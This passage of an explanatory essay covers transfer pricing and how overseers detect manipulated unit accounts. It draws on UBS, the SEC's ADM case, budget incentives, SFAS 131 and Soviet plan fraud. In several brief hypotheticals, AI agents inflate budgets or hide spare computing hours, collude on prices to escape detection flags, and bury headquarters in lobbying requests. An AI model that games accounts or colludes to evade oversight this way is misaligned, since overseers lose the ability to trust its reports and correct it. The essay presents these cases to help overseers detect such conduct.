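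Several of the rules would help an overseer find a mistaken price. CEBS wanted an independent unit to monitor the prices, and it wanted the people who ran the system to have no profit target for that work. It also wanted banks to measure any profit or loss that the pricing function made and disclose it internally. In the example carry trade, this disclosure would reveal the $20 million subsidy if the treasury had borrowed long-term, but not if it had borrowed overnight.

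Management may still want to subsidize a unit, as UBS did when it used cheap funding to help its investment bank grow. CEBS asked for separate approval and reporting of such incentives. The desk in the example would then pay the full 5.3% and report a loss of $10 million, with a $20 million subsidy on a separate line. It would receive the same money as before, but an overseer could see who approved the subsidy and ask whether the tranches were worth the subsidy.

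The reforms generally didn't let units refuse the treasury's price. Four of the five banks CEBS had interviewed made their divisions use the central treasury. Grant also recommends that only the treasury borrow from the wholesale market. At some of the banks surveyed, units had borrowed outside and lent the money to the treasury at a higher rate, making a riskless profit at the bank's expense. Central borrowing ends this trade, but the overseer can no longer see what outsiders would charge an individual unit. CEBS's partial substitute was to align internal prices with wholesale market prices where these existed.

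In December 2010 the Basel Committee also published minimum standards for the liquid assets and stable funding a bank must have, so supervisors did not rely on prices alone. A bank that calculates its internal prices badly still has to meet these standards.

### Testing the price-setter's assumptions

An internal price set by headquarters reflects headquarters' assumptions. UBS set a single rate on the assumption that its risk controls would catch whatever the rate missed. The rate contained no information about the CDO desk, and the desk's reported profit was only as reliable as that assumption.

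Internal charges that are too high are easier to discover than charges that are too low. BBC producers complained about expensive library loans and bought their records at HMV, but a trader has no reason to complain about cheap funding. The bank branches that raise deposits are the most likely to object, since Grant found that banks typically underpaid them. But a branch that has to pass its deposits to the treasury can't sell them elsewhere for a better price.

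An overseer can look for undercharging by recalculating a unit's profit at higher rates. In the illustrative carry trade, the profit disappears if the charge rises by 0.1 percentage points, so the desk's case for holding the tranches depends on the treasury having set the charge almost exactly right. A unit that would still be profitable if its funding cost one percentage point more is much less sensitive to an error in the charge. The overseer could reasonably test the fastest-growing units first, because a unit will use more of a resource when the price is too low, although it may also be growing because it is good at its work.

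Suppose headquarters charges the coding unit $3 for every hour of computing, but an hour at the busiest time costs the organization $6 because other work has to wait. A job worth $40 that takes ten of those hours earns the unit a reported profit of $10 but loses the organization $20. AI agents told to maximize their unit's reported profit would take on as many of these jobs as they could find, and an overseer who noticed the losses might blame the agents for headquarters' mistake.

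## How do managers manipulate internal prices and budgets?

UBS's managers seem to have believed that their internal price was good enough. But according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), executives at Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), an American crop trader and processor, changed the prices of past sales between units so that one unit would seem to grow as fast as they had promised investors. On 27 January 2026 the SEC settled with ADM and two former executives, and sued a third.

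The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) contains the settled findings. ADM, its former finance chief Ray Young, and Vince Macciocchi, who ran the unit in question, accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order does not bind the third executive, Vikram Luthar, who denies wrongdoing and is contesting the lawsuit, so the claims about his role are still allegations.

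### What ADM told investors

Two of ADM's three segments (Ag Services and Oilseeds, and Carbohydrate Solutions) deal mainly in commodities such as soybeans and corn. The third and smallest, Nutrition, buys from both and makes ingredients for food and animal feed. From January 2020 to July 2022, ADM repeatedly told investors to expect Nutrition's operating profit to grow by 15% to 20% a year.

Nutrition mattered more than its size suggests, because investors generally pay more for a dollar of profit from an ingredients business than from a commodities business. Suppose they pay $20 for a dollar of profit from Nutrition and $10 for a dollar from oilseeds. Moving $10 million of profit from oilseeds to Nutrition then leaves the company's earnings unchanged but makes it look $100 million more valuable.

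Investors also had a reason to trust the split, because ADM's accounts stated that it recorded sales between segments "at amounts approximating market". Its internal policy required each segment to act in its own interest and treat the other like an outsider. If the segments had followed that policy, Nutrition's profit would have been roughly what an independent company would have earned in its place.

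### Repricing past sales

Nutrition regularly bought white flake, a soybean product, from the oilseeds segment. Late in 2020 the price of the raw material rose sharply, which threatened Nutrition's profit for 2021. Some executives suggested lowering the growth forecast. Instead, the SEC found, Macciocchi helped devise a plan to reprice past transactions, and Young negligently approved it. The oilseeds segment gave Nutrition a rebate worth $20.7 million over the four quarters of 2021. The original contracts did not provide for a rebate, and ADM had no evidence that an outside customer would have received one. Nutrition reported growth of 20%, exactly its target, but would have grown by 17% without the rebate.

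The adjustments in 2022 were smaller, and Nutrition still missed its target. The carbohydrates segment gave Nutrition a $2.5 million rebate on sales it had already recorded. The oilseeds segment, which had begun negotiating new white flake prices with Nutrition in August, applied the better terms to sales from the first half of the year, which added another $6.6 million. With these adjustments, Nutrition reported growth of 7% rather than 5%. The SEC also found a $4.7 million adjustment in 2019 that left the carbohydrates segment selling one product to Nutrition for less than it cost to make.

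The 2021 rebate made the 2022 target harder to reach. ADM reported a 2021 profit of $691 million for Nutrition. Without the rebate, the profit would have been about $670 million, and 15% growth would have required about $771 million in 2022. In October 2022, Nutrition was forecasting $770 million, so it was short of its target largely because the 2021 result was inflated. The forecast later fell to $735 million, which would have been too low to meet the target even without the rebate.

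The same effect complicates the SEC's growth figure of 5% for 2022, which appears to compare a corrected result for 2022 with an uncorrected one for 2021. Removing the adjustments from both years gives growth of about 8%, more than ADM reported. To measure growth accurately, an overseer who corrects one year's results also has to correct the previous year's.

### Why the sellers agreed

Nutrition gained only what other segments lost, so ADM's total profit stayed the same. The segments' books also matched, because the buyer and seller recorded the same rebate. An overseer could have checked the group's total and reconciled every internal sale without finding a discrepancy.

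The oilseeds segment had a reason to agree to a rebate that reduced its own profit. In 2020 and 2021, ADM based bonuses for eligible employees throughout the company partly on Nutrition's growth. Macciocchi told Luthar that these bonus plans made an oilseeds executive "severely motivated" to help. The rebate also cost the oilseeds segment only about 0.7% of its 2021 profit, while adding about 3% to Nutrition's.

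By 2022 the sellers were less willing. Macciocchi wrote that oilseeds executives were accusing Nutrition of begging for money, and that one had told him "the charitable bank is closed". He told the sellers they had already done too much. An overseer could have learned a lot from these refusals, but they happened in private conversations and messages, and the segments made the transfers anyway. The published accounts showed only sales supposedly at market prices.

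### The case against Luthar

Luthar was Nutrition's finance chief from January 2020 until April 2022, when he became finance chief of the whole company. The SEC (2026) alleges in its complaint that he orchestrated the 2021 and 2022 adjustments and sized them to fit the shortfall. In December 2020, Nutrition expected to miss its profit goal by about $5 million, and its staff estimated that it needed a transfer of $5 million to $8 million. By the end of January, the gap exceeded $20 million, and Luthar allegedly raised the request to match. The executives agreed on the amount before they looked for a justification.

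According to the complaint, Nutrition's finance staff had suggested terms closer to those outside customers received, which would have compensated Nutrition gradually over 2021 and 2022. Luthar allegedly rejected the suggestion because the money would arrive too late to count toward the 2021 target.

ADM's controller, the executive responsible for its accounting records, refused retroactive transfers in September 2022 because no contract required them. The SEC alleges that Luthar kept pressing her and that she told a colleague she could not take many more angry calls. About a month before year-end, she approved the $2.5 million rebate.

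Luthar's lawyer calls the allegations meritless. He argues, in a statement quoted by Neeley in *ADM Pays $40 Million in SEC Settlement*, that the transactions were transparent, that people at ADM approved them in good faith, and that the SEC is blaming Luthar for long-standing business practices. He adds that ADM's internal investigation did not find that Luthar had behaved improperly. He does not dispute in the statement that profit moved between the segments. Much of the case will probably depend on what Luthar knew and intended, which price records could not settle.

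The SEC alleges that Luthar received a $130,000 bonus based partly on Nutrition's 2021 result, and sold almost $1.9 million of shares at inflated prices. But ADM said the misstatements had not affected bonus payouts, according to a news report quoted by Farm Policy News. Both statements about bonuses could be true if other measures in the bonus formula were enough to earn the same payout.

### How the case came to light

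ADM learned of the SEC's investigation in June 2023, and the SEC asked it for documents about sales between Nutrition and the other two segments. ADM then hired lawyers and forensic accountants to investigate. The SEC did not say in its order or complaint why it began investigating. It may have noticed something in the published accounts or received a tip, so the case is not evidence that unit accounts expose this kind of manipulation.

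On 21 January 2024, ADM announced the internal investigation, suspended Luthar and withdrew its forecast for Nutrition. Its shares fell 24% on the next trading day, even though the suspect transfers had not changed the company's total profit. Investors were probably reacting to the suspension and the uncertainty as well as to the transfers.

ADM's own corrections went much further than the SEC's findings. The table shows the changes to each segment's operating profit in the amended annual report (*Form 10-K/A*) that ADM filed in November 2024.

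| Segment | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | −$59 million | −$68 million | −$31 million |
| Ag Services and Oilseeds | +$24 million | +$15 million | +$1 million |
| Carbohydrate Solutions | +$35 million | +$53 million | +$30 million |
| Total | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The adjustments the SEC treats as fraudulent account for $20.7 million of the $59 million in errors for 2021 and $9.1 million of the $68 million for 2022. ADM attributes the rest to other internal sales at prices that were not close to market prices. In March 2024, ADM had called all of these errors immaterial in a note reproduced in CapEdge's *Segment and Geographic Information*.

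ADM also overstated the sales between its segments. It originally reported $6.7 billion for 2022, but the corrected figure is $3.1 billion, mainly because it had counted many sales within a segment as sales between segments. It found some of these mistakes only while testing new controls in 2024. An overseer comparing internal prices with market prices would have started from a list in which more than half of the sales, by value, should not have been included.

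ADM paid a $40 million penalty. The SEC found that Macciocchi had violated the anti-fraud laws. He agreed to pay $529,343, including interest, and may not serve as an officer or director of a public company for three years. Young, whom the SEC found negligent, agreed to pay $650,610, more than Macciocchi because he had to give up more of his gains. The SEC wants a court to fine Luthar, bar him permanently from such posts and make him return some of his pay. *More than 30 years after fraud at Archer Daniels Midland* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the Justice Department closed a criminal investigation without bringing charges. A judge refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in March 2025, according to *Fed Judge Denies ADM Dismissal Motions* (Neeley, 2025), and Investigate Midwest described the case as ongoing in early 2026.

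### Bonuses that depend on a budget

ADM's executives had a profit target and a way to shift profit to help meet it. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that paying people to meet a budget gives them a reason to lie, both when they negotiate the budget and when they report the result.

Suppose a manager expects her division to earn $10 million. She will receive a $100,000 bonus if it meets its budget, nothing if it falls short, and no more if it does better. She first pads the budget by persuading headquarters that $8 million is ambitious. If the division then earns $11 million, the extra $3 million doesn't raise her bonus, so she may hide it by booking some of next year's costs early. If the division is heading for $7.5 million, she may offer customers a discount to order in December instead of January. If it is heading for $5 million, the bonus is out of reach, so she may as well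 book more costs now to make next year's budget easier to meet.

The overseer sees a profit of about $8 million whether the division would have earned $7.5 million or $11 million without the manipulation. The discounts also cost the company money.

Jensen's remedy was to make pay rise in a straight line with performance, with no jump at the target and no cap. If a manager earns 1% of profit regardless of the budget target, moving $500,000 of profit from next year into this year raises her pay by $5,000 now and lowers it by $5,000 next year. She also has no reason to argue for a low target.

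Linear pay would not have been enough to prevent profit shifting at ADM, because someone who earns 1% of Nutrition's profit still gains from every dollar moved in from another segment. Paying everyone for the group's total profit would remove that gain, but it would also remove the sellers' reason to refuse a bad price, as McAdams and Malone's formula for internal monopolists does. An overseer would do better to pay each segment's managers for that segment's profit and watch for attempts to move profit between segments.

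### The ratchet effect

Headquarters often bases next year's target on this year's result. In the ratchet effect, managers expect this and hold back, because a good result would only lead to a harder target.

Suppose a manager could save $100,000 a year by reorganizing her unit, but would do it only if she earned at least $20,000 from it. Her bonus is 10% of what the unit saves against its budget. If headquarters promises to leave the budget alone for five years, she earns $50,000 and reorganizes. If headquarters will cut the budget by the full saving after one year, she earns only $10,000, so she doesn't reorganize. Headquarters then loses $500,000 in savings over the five years because it tried to collect them too soon. Soviet factory managers had the same reason to hold back, and some also falsified their output.

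This makes waste hard to see. If the coding unit found a way to do each of its 100 monthly jobs in eight hours of computing instead of ten, headquarters might cut its monthly budget from 1,000 hours to 800. To keep the hours, the unit could go on drawing all 1,000 and use the spare 200 for something else. Unlike the earlier diversion of 200 hours, this one would leave the hours drawn per job at the ten that headquarters expected.

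An overseer who cuts a unit's budget whenever it reports a saving recovers money quickly but teaches the unit to stop reporting savings. Basing the unit's target on what outside suppliers need reduces this problem, because the target does not get harder when the unit improves. An organization with no comparable outside suppliers can fix its targets for several years and accept that some will turn out too easy.

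### Lobbying headquarters

A unit can also improve its accounts by persuading headquarters to change a price, a budget or a rule. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this behaviour in 1988 and called it "influence activities". When people at headquarters can change how much others receive, those others spend time lobbying them instead of working.

In a simple lobbying contest, headquarters will give an extra $100,000 to one of two units, and each unit's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on lobbying. If both want to maximize their expected gain, each will spend $25,000 on presentations and meetings. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each still has the same even chance that a coin toss would have given it at no cost.

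Milgrom and Roberts concluded that an organization can be better off if its decision-makers sometimes refuse to listen, even though they will miss some useful information. For example, headquarters might set a rule in advance for dividing the budget and hear no appeals until the following year.

When headquarters sets internal prices, managers have a reason to lobby it because their unit's profit depends on its decision. If the coding unit can buy computing elsewhere for $3 an hour, the computing unit gains little by persuading headquarters to set a price of $4. It would gain more from a rule against buying outside, so an overseer should be wary of a seller that asks for one.

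The cost of lobbying is easy to miss because no unit bills for it. ADM's executives held weeks of meetings about the white flake rebate, and any cost of that time would have looked like an ordinary management expense. AI agents could make the problem worse, because a unit of agents can write a hundred persuasive requests at very little cost, while people at headquarters still have to read them.

### Running up the AI bill

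Managers usually manipulate costs to make them look low. In 2026, some employees instead inflated their AI token use because their workplaces treated high use as a sign of good performance, a practice often called "tokenmaxxing". Lichtenberg writes that it ended in the same month as Amazon's huge AI bill. Nobody has shown how much of that bill came from tokenmaxxing, and a company that removes its caps should expect honest use to rise as well.

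The practice could make a large bill nearly useless as a warning. Suppose an overseer checks teams that spend more than $1,500 a month to find agents stuck in expensive loops. A team with a stuck agent exceeds that amount 80% of the time, and an ordinary team exceeds it 4% of the time, so a large bill multiplies the odds of a stuck agent by 20. Then the company publishes a ranking, and half of all teams start spending more than $1,500 for show. Now 90% of teams with a stuck agent exceed the threshold, but so do 52% of the others, so a large bill multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

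The overseer could not easily spot the padding, because honest use varies so much. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that an AI agent can need 5 to 30 times as many tokens for a task as an ordinary chatbot exchange. One honest task might therefore use six times as many tokens as another, so someone who had tripled their use with padding could plausibly blame harder tasks.

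A ranking by use also penalizes people who save money. An engineer who adopted the tool that Jenkins uses to get blunt answers would fall in the ranking. Ranking people by cost per finished job would be better, although they might then split one job into several. A hard budget is simpler, since a team that wastes tokens for show will have fewer left for its work.

### Does manipulation leave traces?

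Suspicious timing is the easiest sign of manipulation to look for. The SEC alleges that ADM made both of the 2022 adjustments in December, when the year's result was almost certain. But the 2021 rebate came in four quarterly instalments, so a check of only the last few weeks of the year would have missed most of it. A more useful check is to compare the date the units agreed a price with the date the goods changed hands. In 2022 Nutrition received better terms on goods it had bought months earlier. Honest suppliers also give rebates after a sale, for instance when a customer has bought a large volume, but the contract normally provides for them in advance.

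Internal terms that no outside customer gets are stronger evidence of manipulation, because an overseer can check them without knowing what anyone intended. ADM's executives preferred to call the white flake rebate "risk sharing". Real risk sharing would have required Nutrition to give something in return, such as a promise to pay extra if soybean prices fell, but the SEC alleges that nobody asked Nutrition for any concession. An overseer can't use this test on a computing unit that serves only its own organization, because there are no comparable outside customers.

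A result exactly on target is also suspicious, but less so than it looks. If honest units' growth varies around the target with a standard deviation of five percentage points, it will land on the target or up to half a point above it about 4% of the time. If manipulators land there half the time, such a result multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 12. This calculation assumes that the target was set first. ADM raised Nutrition's 2021 target from 15% to 20% in July, when half the year was over and the rebate was already in place, so hitting it was less of a coincidence. In 2022 the manipulated result missed the target by a wide margin, so this test would not have flagged it.

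An overseer could also check whether price changes follow the buyer's needs. The price of white flake should depend on the price of soybeans, not on how far Nutrition is from its profit goal. In 2021 these influences were hard to separate because expensive soybeans had caused Nutrition's shortfall. They were easier to separate in 2022, when Nutrition's problems included operational failures and a $21 million inventory error unrelated to the price of white flake.

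These checks need a record of every price change, with its date, the contract that allows it and the buyer's profit forecast on that day. People are unlikely to find the pattern by reading totals, because the $6.6 million repricing in 2022 was about 0.2% of ADM's corrected sales between segments that year. Software could flag every price change made after delivery, however small. But two colluding units, whether run by people or AI agents, could still avoid the flag by agreeing on a favourable price before delivery.

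## What do overseers lose when unit-level markets or accounts are removed?

ADM gave investors misleading profit figures for its Nutrition unit, but investors could at least ask where those profits came from. Shareholders who see only a company's total have much less to ask about. The cleanest way to measure how much unit accounts help overseers would be to take them away from some overseers, leave them with others, and compare the results. A US accounting rule came fairly close to this in 1998 by making many companies reveal more about their units and letting others reveal less.

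The rule, Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 131 (SFAS 131), changed the accounts that shareholders saw but not the trade between units. Research on it therefore concerns the loss of accounts, not the loss of an internal market, so it can't test Goldman and Gorton's prediction that owners lose information when two firms that trade with each other merge. It can test whether shareholders value a company differently when they see each unit's results, and whether its managers then behave differently.

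### Units that SFAS 131 revealed

SFAS 131 required companies to report results for the units that their senior managers used to judge performance. Under the previous rule, companies reported by industry, and a company could define its industry so broadly that it seemed to have only one business. Under SFAS 131, IBM went from one reported segment to seven.

Companies also had to redo earlier years' figures in the new form, which gave researchers two reports on the same company for the same year. Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, compared the two reports for 2,999 companies. The number reporting more than one line of business rose from 664 under the old rule to 1,207 under the new one. To make sure that only the reporting had changed, Berger and Hann dropped the fifth of their original sample whose totals differed between the two reports,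 for instance after a merger.

The new reports showed losses that profits elsewhere in the company had covered. The average number of reported units rose by 27%, while the number with a loss rose by 45%.

They also showed that some units relied on other units' cash. Suppose one unit earns $100 million in cash and invests $60 million, while another earns $20 million and invests $50 million. The whole company earns $120 million and invests $110 million, so its combined accounts show no shortfall. Separate accounts show that the second unit needed another $30 million, which probably came from the first. Berger and Hann added up such shortfalls, subtracted any shortfall of the whole company, and divided by the company's market value. On this measure, average transfers rose from 1.6% of market value in the old reports to 2.2% in the new ones. A transfer is not necessarily wasteful, since part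 of headquarters' job is to move cash from mature businesses to growing ones.

Shareholders seem to have learned bad news from the new reports. Berger and Hann compared each company's value with what its businesses would have been worth as separate firms. Before the reports came out, companies that had appeared to have a single business but really had several were worth about 7% less than comparable single-business firms. Afterwards the gap was about 20%, similar to the 16% for companies that had reported several businesses all along. So investors had guessed only part of the truth beforehand. The fall might reflect bad management that the old reports had concealed, or the cost of showing competitors which businesses were profitable. Berger and Hann could not separate the two explanations.

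Most of the surprise was bad news. Suppose an investor had known the new figures a year early, bought shares in companies whose forecast sales and profits looked better under the new rule, and bet against those whose forecasts looked worse. The investor would have beaten comparable shares by about 14% over the year, with nearly all of that gain coming from the bets against the second group.

However, some of what the new reports showed was no surprise. Companies whose internal transfers became visible were already worth about 19% less than others before the reports came out.

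Berger and Hann also looked for a change in managers' behaviour. Among 428 companies whose reported units had changed, for each extra 1% of market value in transfers that the new rule revealed, companies cut their transfers by about 0.5% in the following year. Better monitoring should produce this result, but Berger and Hann point out that managers could also have reallocated costs between units to make the transfers look smaller. The fall could also be ordinary fluctuation. A unit that builds a factory one year will usually invest less the next, so its measured transfer will fall whether or not anyone is watching. They tried to account for this by controlling for how cheaply the market valued the company, but that is a poor guide to whether one of its units has just built a factory. I put more weight on their evidence that investors learned something than on their evidence that managers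 reformed.

More detailed accounts were not always more accurate. For companies that reported more units, a simple formula predicted sales slightly better with the new figures than with the old ones, but its average error in predicting earnings rose from 7.5% of the share price with the old figures to 8.9% with the new. One likely reason is that SFAS 131 let each company define a unit's profit in its own way, including whatever internal charges it used. Human analysts predicted earnings better after the new reports came out, perhaps because they could adjust for these differences. An overseer in their position can rely more on a unit's sales to outsiders than on its profit, which depends on internal charges like those at UBS and ADM.

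### Companies that stopped reporting profit by region

SFAS 131 also let most multinationals stop disclosing profit by region, though they still had to disclose sales by region. Former members of the boards that wrote the standard said privately that this was a concession to companies, which had complained about the extra work of reporting more lines of business.

Shareholders of these companies could still see total foreign profit, because a separate regulation required companies to disclose it. But suppose a company earns $50 million in Germany and then opens a business in Brazil that loses $10 million. The shareholders see foreign profit fall to $40 million and can't tell whether the German business has weakened or the Brazilian one was a mistake.

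*Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* (Hope and Thomas, 2007) followed 502 American companies that made an average of 37% of their sales abroad. About 74% stopped reporting regional profits. Over the next five years, their foreign sales grew by about 34%, compared with about 15% at companies that continued to report (log changes of 0.29 and 0.14), but the faster growth did not bring better results.

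| Measure | Stopped reporting: start | Stopped reporting: end | Continued reporting: start | Continued reporting: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign profit margin | 6.3% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Return on total assets | 5.4% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Tobin's q | 2.05 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 1.87 |

Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares plus its debts and other liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. The starting figures for margins are from the first year under the new rule, and those in the other two rows are from the year before it. The differences in q and return on assets were not statistically significant at the start, but both were at the end.

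Hope and Thomas interpret this as empire building: managers expand a business beyond its most profitable size because running a bigger one brings them pay, status or security. Shareholders who can see that a region is losing money can object to the expansion. In a small subsample, the pattern was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board, as one would expect if accounts matter most when other overseers are weak.

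Companies chose whether to stop reporting, so those that stopped may have been poorly run companies that had more to hide and would have done badly anyway. Hope and Thomas offer good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If these companies were just badly run, or just keen on growth, the difference should also have appeared in their American operations, and it didn't. Their foreign sales had not grown unusually fast before the rule changed either. Hope and Thomas also found no sign in share prices, or in the forecasts of analysts and managers, that anyone expected these companies to do worse.

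Managers who already planned a risky foreign expansion may have stopped reporting to conceal it, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The managers' forecasts covered only one year and 91 companies, so a five-year plan might not have shown up in them. Hope and Thomas acknowledge that they can't prove the missing accounts caused the expansion.

The margins are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Margins at companies that stopped reporting stayed almost flat, and the gap opened because the other companies improved. The groups had also switched places before the rule took effect, when companies that would go on reporting had higher foreign margins for three years and then lower ones for two. The growth in foreign sales is more convincing because it occurred only in the operations that shareholders could no longer see clearly, and only in the years when they couldn't.

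The managers presumably still had regional accounts, so only the outside overseers lost information. The same could easily happen in an AI-run organization if the agents used detailed accounts for each unit while the humans received only a monthly total.

### Fraud in the Soviet planned economy

The Soviet Union directed its economy from the centre, but it did have prices. Planners fixed these prices themselves and usually used them to set a factory's quota in rubles. A factory that disliked its supplier's steel normally couldn't buy from another supplier. Profit mattered much less than the quota. A director who missed a monthly quota by one percentage point lost a bonus that was typically worth 20% to 50% of basic salary.

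Many managers who couldn't meet the quota claimed to have met it. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied such claims using two sets of formerly secret Soviet records. One set summarizes 59 of the 160 trials held during a crackdown in 1946 and 1947. The other covers 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 in which investigators from the Communist Party's control commission considered the fraud proven. Where the records give enough detail, the average fraud covered almost a quarter of the plan.

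The mildest method was to report goods before making them. A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported in August 1943 that it had met that month's quota, although it didn't finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44% short of the next quota, so it again reported that it had met it. The local party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The deception began to be exposed after the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers grumbled that they didn't deserve it.

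Builders in the same city reported unfinished apartment blocks as finished. In the last days of 1960, officials accepted 36 blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. Repairs to housing built in 1959 had already cost 11 million rubles. The city's administrators had awarded themselves a million-ruble bonus for that year's construction.

The most elaborate schemes were in farming. In November 1960, farms in one Ukrainian district were short of potatoes. The state procurement office paid them 340 rubles a ton for 2,000 tons that the farms promised to store until spring. In spring the farms didn't have the potatoes, so they bought them back, on paper, at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton.

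farms' loss = 2,000 × (700 − 340) = 720,000 rubles

The farms could show that they had sold their quota, and the office that it had bought and resold the potatoes at the planned margin. But the people in eastern Ukraine who were supposed to eat the potatoes went without. Elsewhere, farms bought butter in city shops and sold it back to the state at a lower price, so the same butter counted twice toward the plan.

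All these schemes required someone on the other side of the transaction to keep quiet. Harrison notes that a buyer would usually spot a supplier's lie at once, since the buyer needed the goods to meet its own quota. But a factory that would still depend on the same supplier next month had a reason to stay on good terms with it. Local officials had a reason to protect both, because their careers depended on reports of success. The buyer's and seller's books therefore matched, as they did at ADM.

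Letting buyers refuse a price exposes a bad supplier only if the buyers want the goods. It probably would have helped with the unfinished flats, since few people would pay for a flat without a roof if they could get a finished one elsewhere. It's less clear that it would have helped with the potatoes, because the procurement office gained from a sale that existed only on paper and would have had no wish to refuse it.

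### Who detected the fraud, and what happened to them

Soviet overseers relied heavily on informants. Workers, residents and colleagues reported frauds to the party or the newspapers, often when a manager was guilty of other abuses too. Tips also uncover a large share of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but Soviet informants were much less safe. They often complained about their own bosses, who could retaliate, and the authorities did little to protect them.

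Punishment depended more on politics than on the size of the fraud. Soviet courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947. Most went to prison, and four received death sentences. Each additional conspirator added several months to the average sentence in a case. Outside such crackdowns, four out of five party cases ended with a transfer to another job or something milder, and officials considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between these penalties and the amounts involved. The frauds in the party's files cost the state an average of almost 1.7 million rubles, compared with about 125,000 for those that went to trial.

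This leniency had some logic, because experienced managers were scarce and the officials above them were often accomplices. The plan could also be impossible to meet. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted national meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. The party chief of Riazan, a rural province near Moscow, made extravagant promises and appeared to meet them by slaughtering breeding stock, counting meat twice and counting meat that didn't exist yet. He shot himself when the scandal broke in 1961. Harrison argues that the lies did consumers less harm than honest compliance would have, because meeting the quota would have required slaughtering even more animals.

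These archives contain only frauds that somebody discovered and officials chose to record, so they can't show how common fraud was. They also contain no comparison with a similar economy that had markets. Dictatorship, a censored press and bonuses paid only when the target was met would each have encouraged false reports. The evidence does show that a price on every transaction gives little protection against fraud when the buyer has no other supplier and gains by keeping quiet.

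### Soft budgets

The farms' accounts did show that something was wrong. In October 1960 the collective farms of Riazan had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. They expected income of 491 million rubles that year, against 1,040 million in expenses and repayments. Many could not pay their workers, who stopped turning up. A business that had to cover its costs from its own income would have run out of money long before, and its failure would have forced someone to ask why.

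In the late 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described firms in socialist economies as having "soft budget constraints", because their managers expected the state to cover any losses. The state could help with a grant, a tax exemption, a loan that nobody expected the firm to repay, or permission to charge higher prices. The expectation mattered more than any single rescue, because managers who were confident of help asked for as much material and investment as they could get, which contributed to shortages.

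Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that promising to stop the rescues is not enough. Suppose headquarters gives units $100,000 for each project they propose. A good project returns $130,000. A bad one returns $120,000 if headquarters adds another $100,000, and nothing otherwise.

bad project overall = $120,000 − $200,000 = −$80,000

bad project once the first payment is gone = $120,000 − $100,000 = +$20,000

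At the second stage, headquarters cannot recover the first $100,000, so it gains $20,000 by paying again. The unit's managers can work this out in advance, and if they enjoy running projects, they will propose bad ones along with good ones. If one project in three is bad, the average project loses about $6,700, and headquarters would do better to fund none. Headquarters has the same weakness as the owner in Goldman and Gorton's model, who could not credibly threaten to stop production.

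A soft budget also makes a unit's profit harder for an overseer to interpret. Kornai and Ágnes Matits examined the accounts of Hungarian state firms and found that taxes and subsidies had removed most of the connection between a firm's profit before the state intervened and its profit afterwards. An overseer who saw only the final profits would have learned very little about which firms were well run.

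The way headquarters rescues a unit affects whether the overseer can detect the rescue. If the coding unit overspends by $600 and headquarters gives it a $600 grant, the overseer can find a record of the grant. If headquarters instead cuts the price of computing from $3 to $2.50 an hour, a unit that uses 1,200 hours saves the same $600. Its account balances, and the overseer sees only a cheaper input. A budget can therefore be soft even if nobody raises the spending limit.

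### Health services with and without an internal market

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) provides some evidence on removing trade while keeping accounts. In the 1990s its hospitals became semi-independent providers, and other public bodies bought care from them on patients' behalf. After the UK gave Scotland and Wales control of their own health services, both returned to direct management, Scotland in 2004 and Wales in 2009. Northern Ireland kept separate purchasers on paper but had little competition. England kept its market and extended it, letting patients choose among hospitals that received a fixed payment for each treatment. (A law in 2022 reduced the role of competition in England too.)

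In 2014 the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation, two British health research charities, compared the UK's four health systems and found no country consistently ahead. If losing the internal market had seriously weakened oversight, Scotland and Wales should both have fallen behind. In 2012–13 a typical patient waited about 170 days for a hip or knee replacement in Wales, but about 70 days in both England and Scotland. Scotland had no internal market either, so the lack of one can't by itself explain the long waits in Wales.

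Targets seem to have mattered more. In the early 2000s the English government published each hospital's waiting times and threatened to dismiss managers who missed their targets. Carol Propper and colleagues found that this shortened English waits compared with Scottish ones. Scotland later put more pressure on its hospitals to meet targets, and its waits shortened too. A government can shorten waits by command if it measures each hospital separately.

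Competition among English hospitals also shows that buyers respond to what they can see. Propper and colleagues found that in the 1990s, when hospitals could compete on price, those with more rivals had shorter waiting times but more deaths after heart attacks. Purchasers could see the waiting times, but nobody published the death rates until the end of the decade. Researchers found that after 2006, when prices were fixed and more information about quality was available, competition was associated with fewer such deaths. The fact that a purchaser stayed with a hospital in the 1990s was therefore poor evidence that its patients were safe.

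The four-country comparison can't isolate the effect of the market, because the countries differ in wealth, health, geography and spending per patient, and each changed several policies at once. Short waits also don't show that an overseer can detect waste or fraud. Scotland ended trade between units but kept publishing what its hospitals spent, so overseers could still compare one hospital's costs with another's. A shareholder who sees only a company total can't compare its units this way.

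As their systems diverged, the four countries collected and defined their statistics differently, so the 2014 comparison had to leave out many measures. This was a loss for all four, because each had been a useful outside benchmark for the others, whether or not its hospitals sold their services.

### Visits from headquarters

An overseer with poor accounts can also inspect a unit in person. Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020), in *When the Boss Comes to Town*, tested whether such visits reduce misconduct. They had no record of managers' visits, so they used changes in airline routes as a proxy. A new route that shortens the journey from headquarters to a factory makes visits easier, and the airline is unlikely to have opened the route because of how that factory behaves.

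In one example, US Airways began flying directly from Philadelphia to Portland, Oregon, in 2006, which saved about two hours. Managers at a Philadelphia headquarters could then visit their company's Portland plant more easily. Heese and Pérez Cavazos compared such plants with the same company's plants in other cities, and with Portland plants whose headquarters were not in Philadelphia. According to their summary in Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, the full sample covered 423,599 facilities between 2000 and 2017, 10,556 of which had at least one recorded violation.

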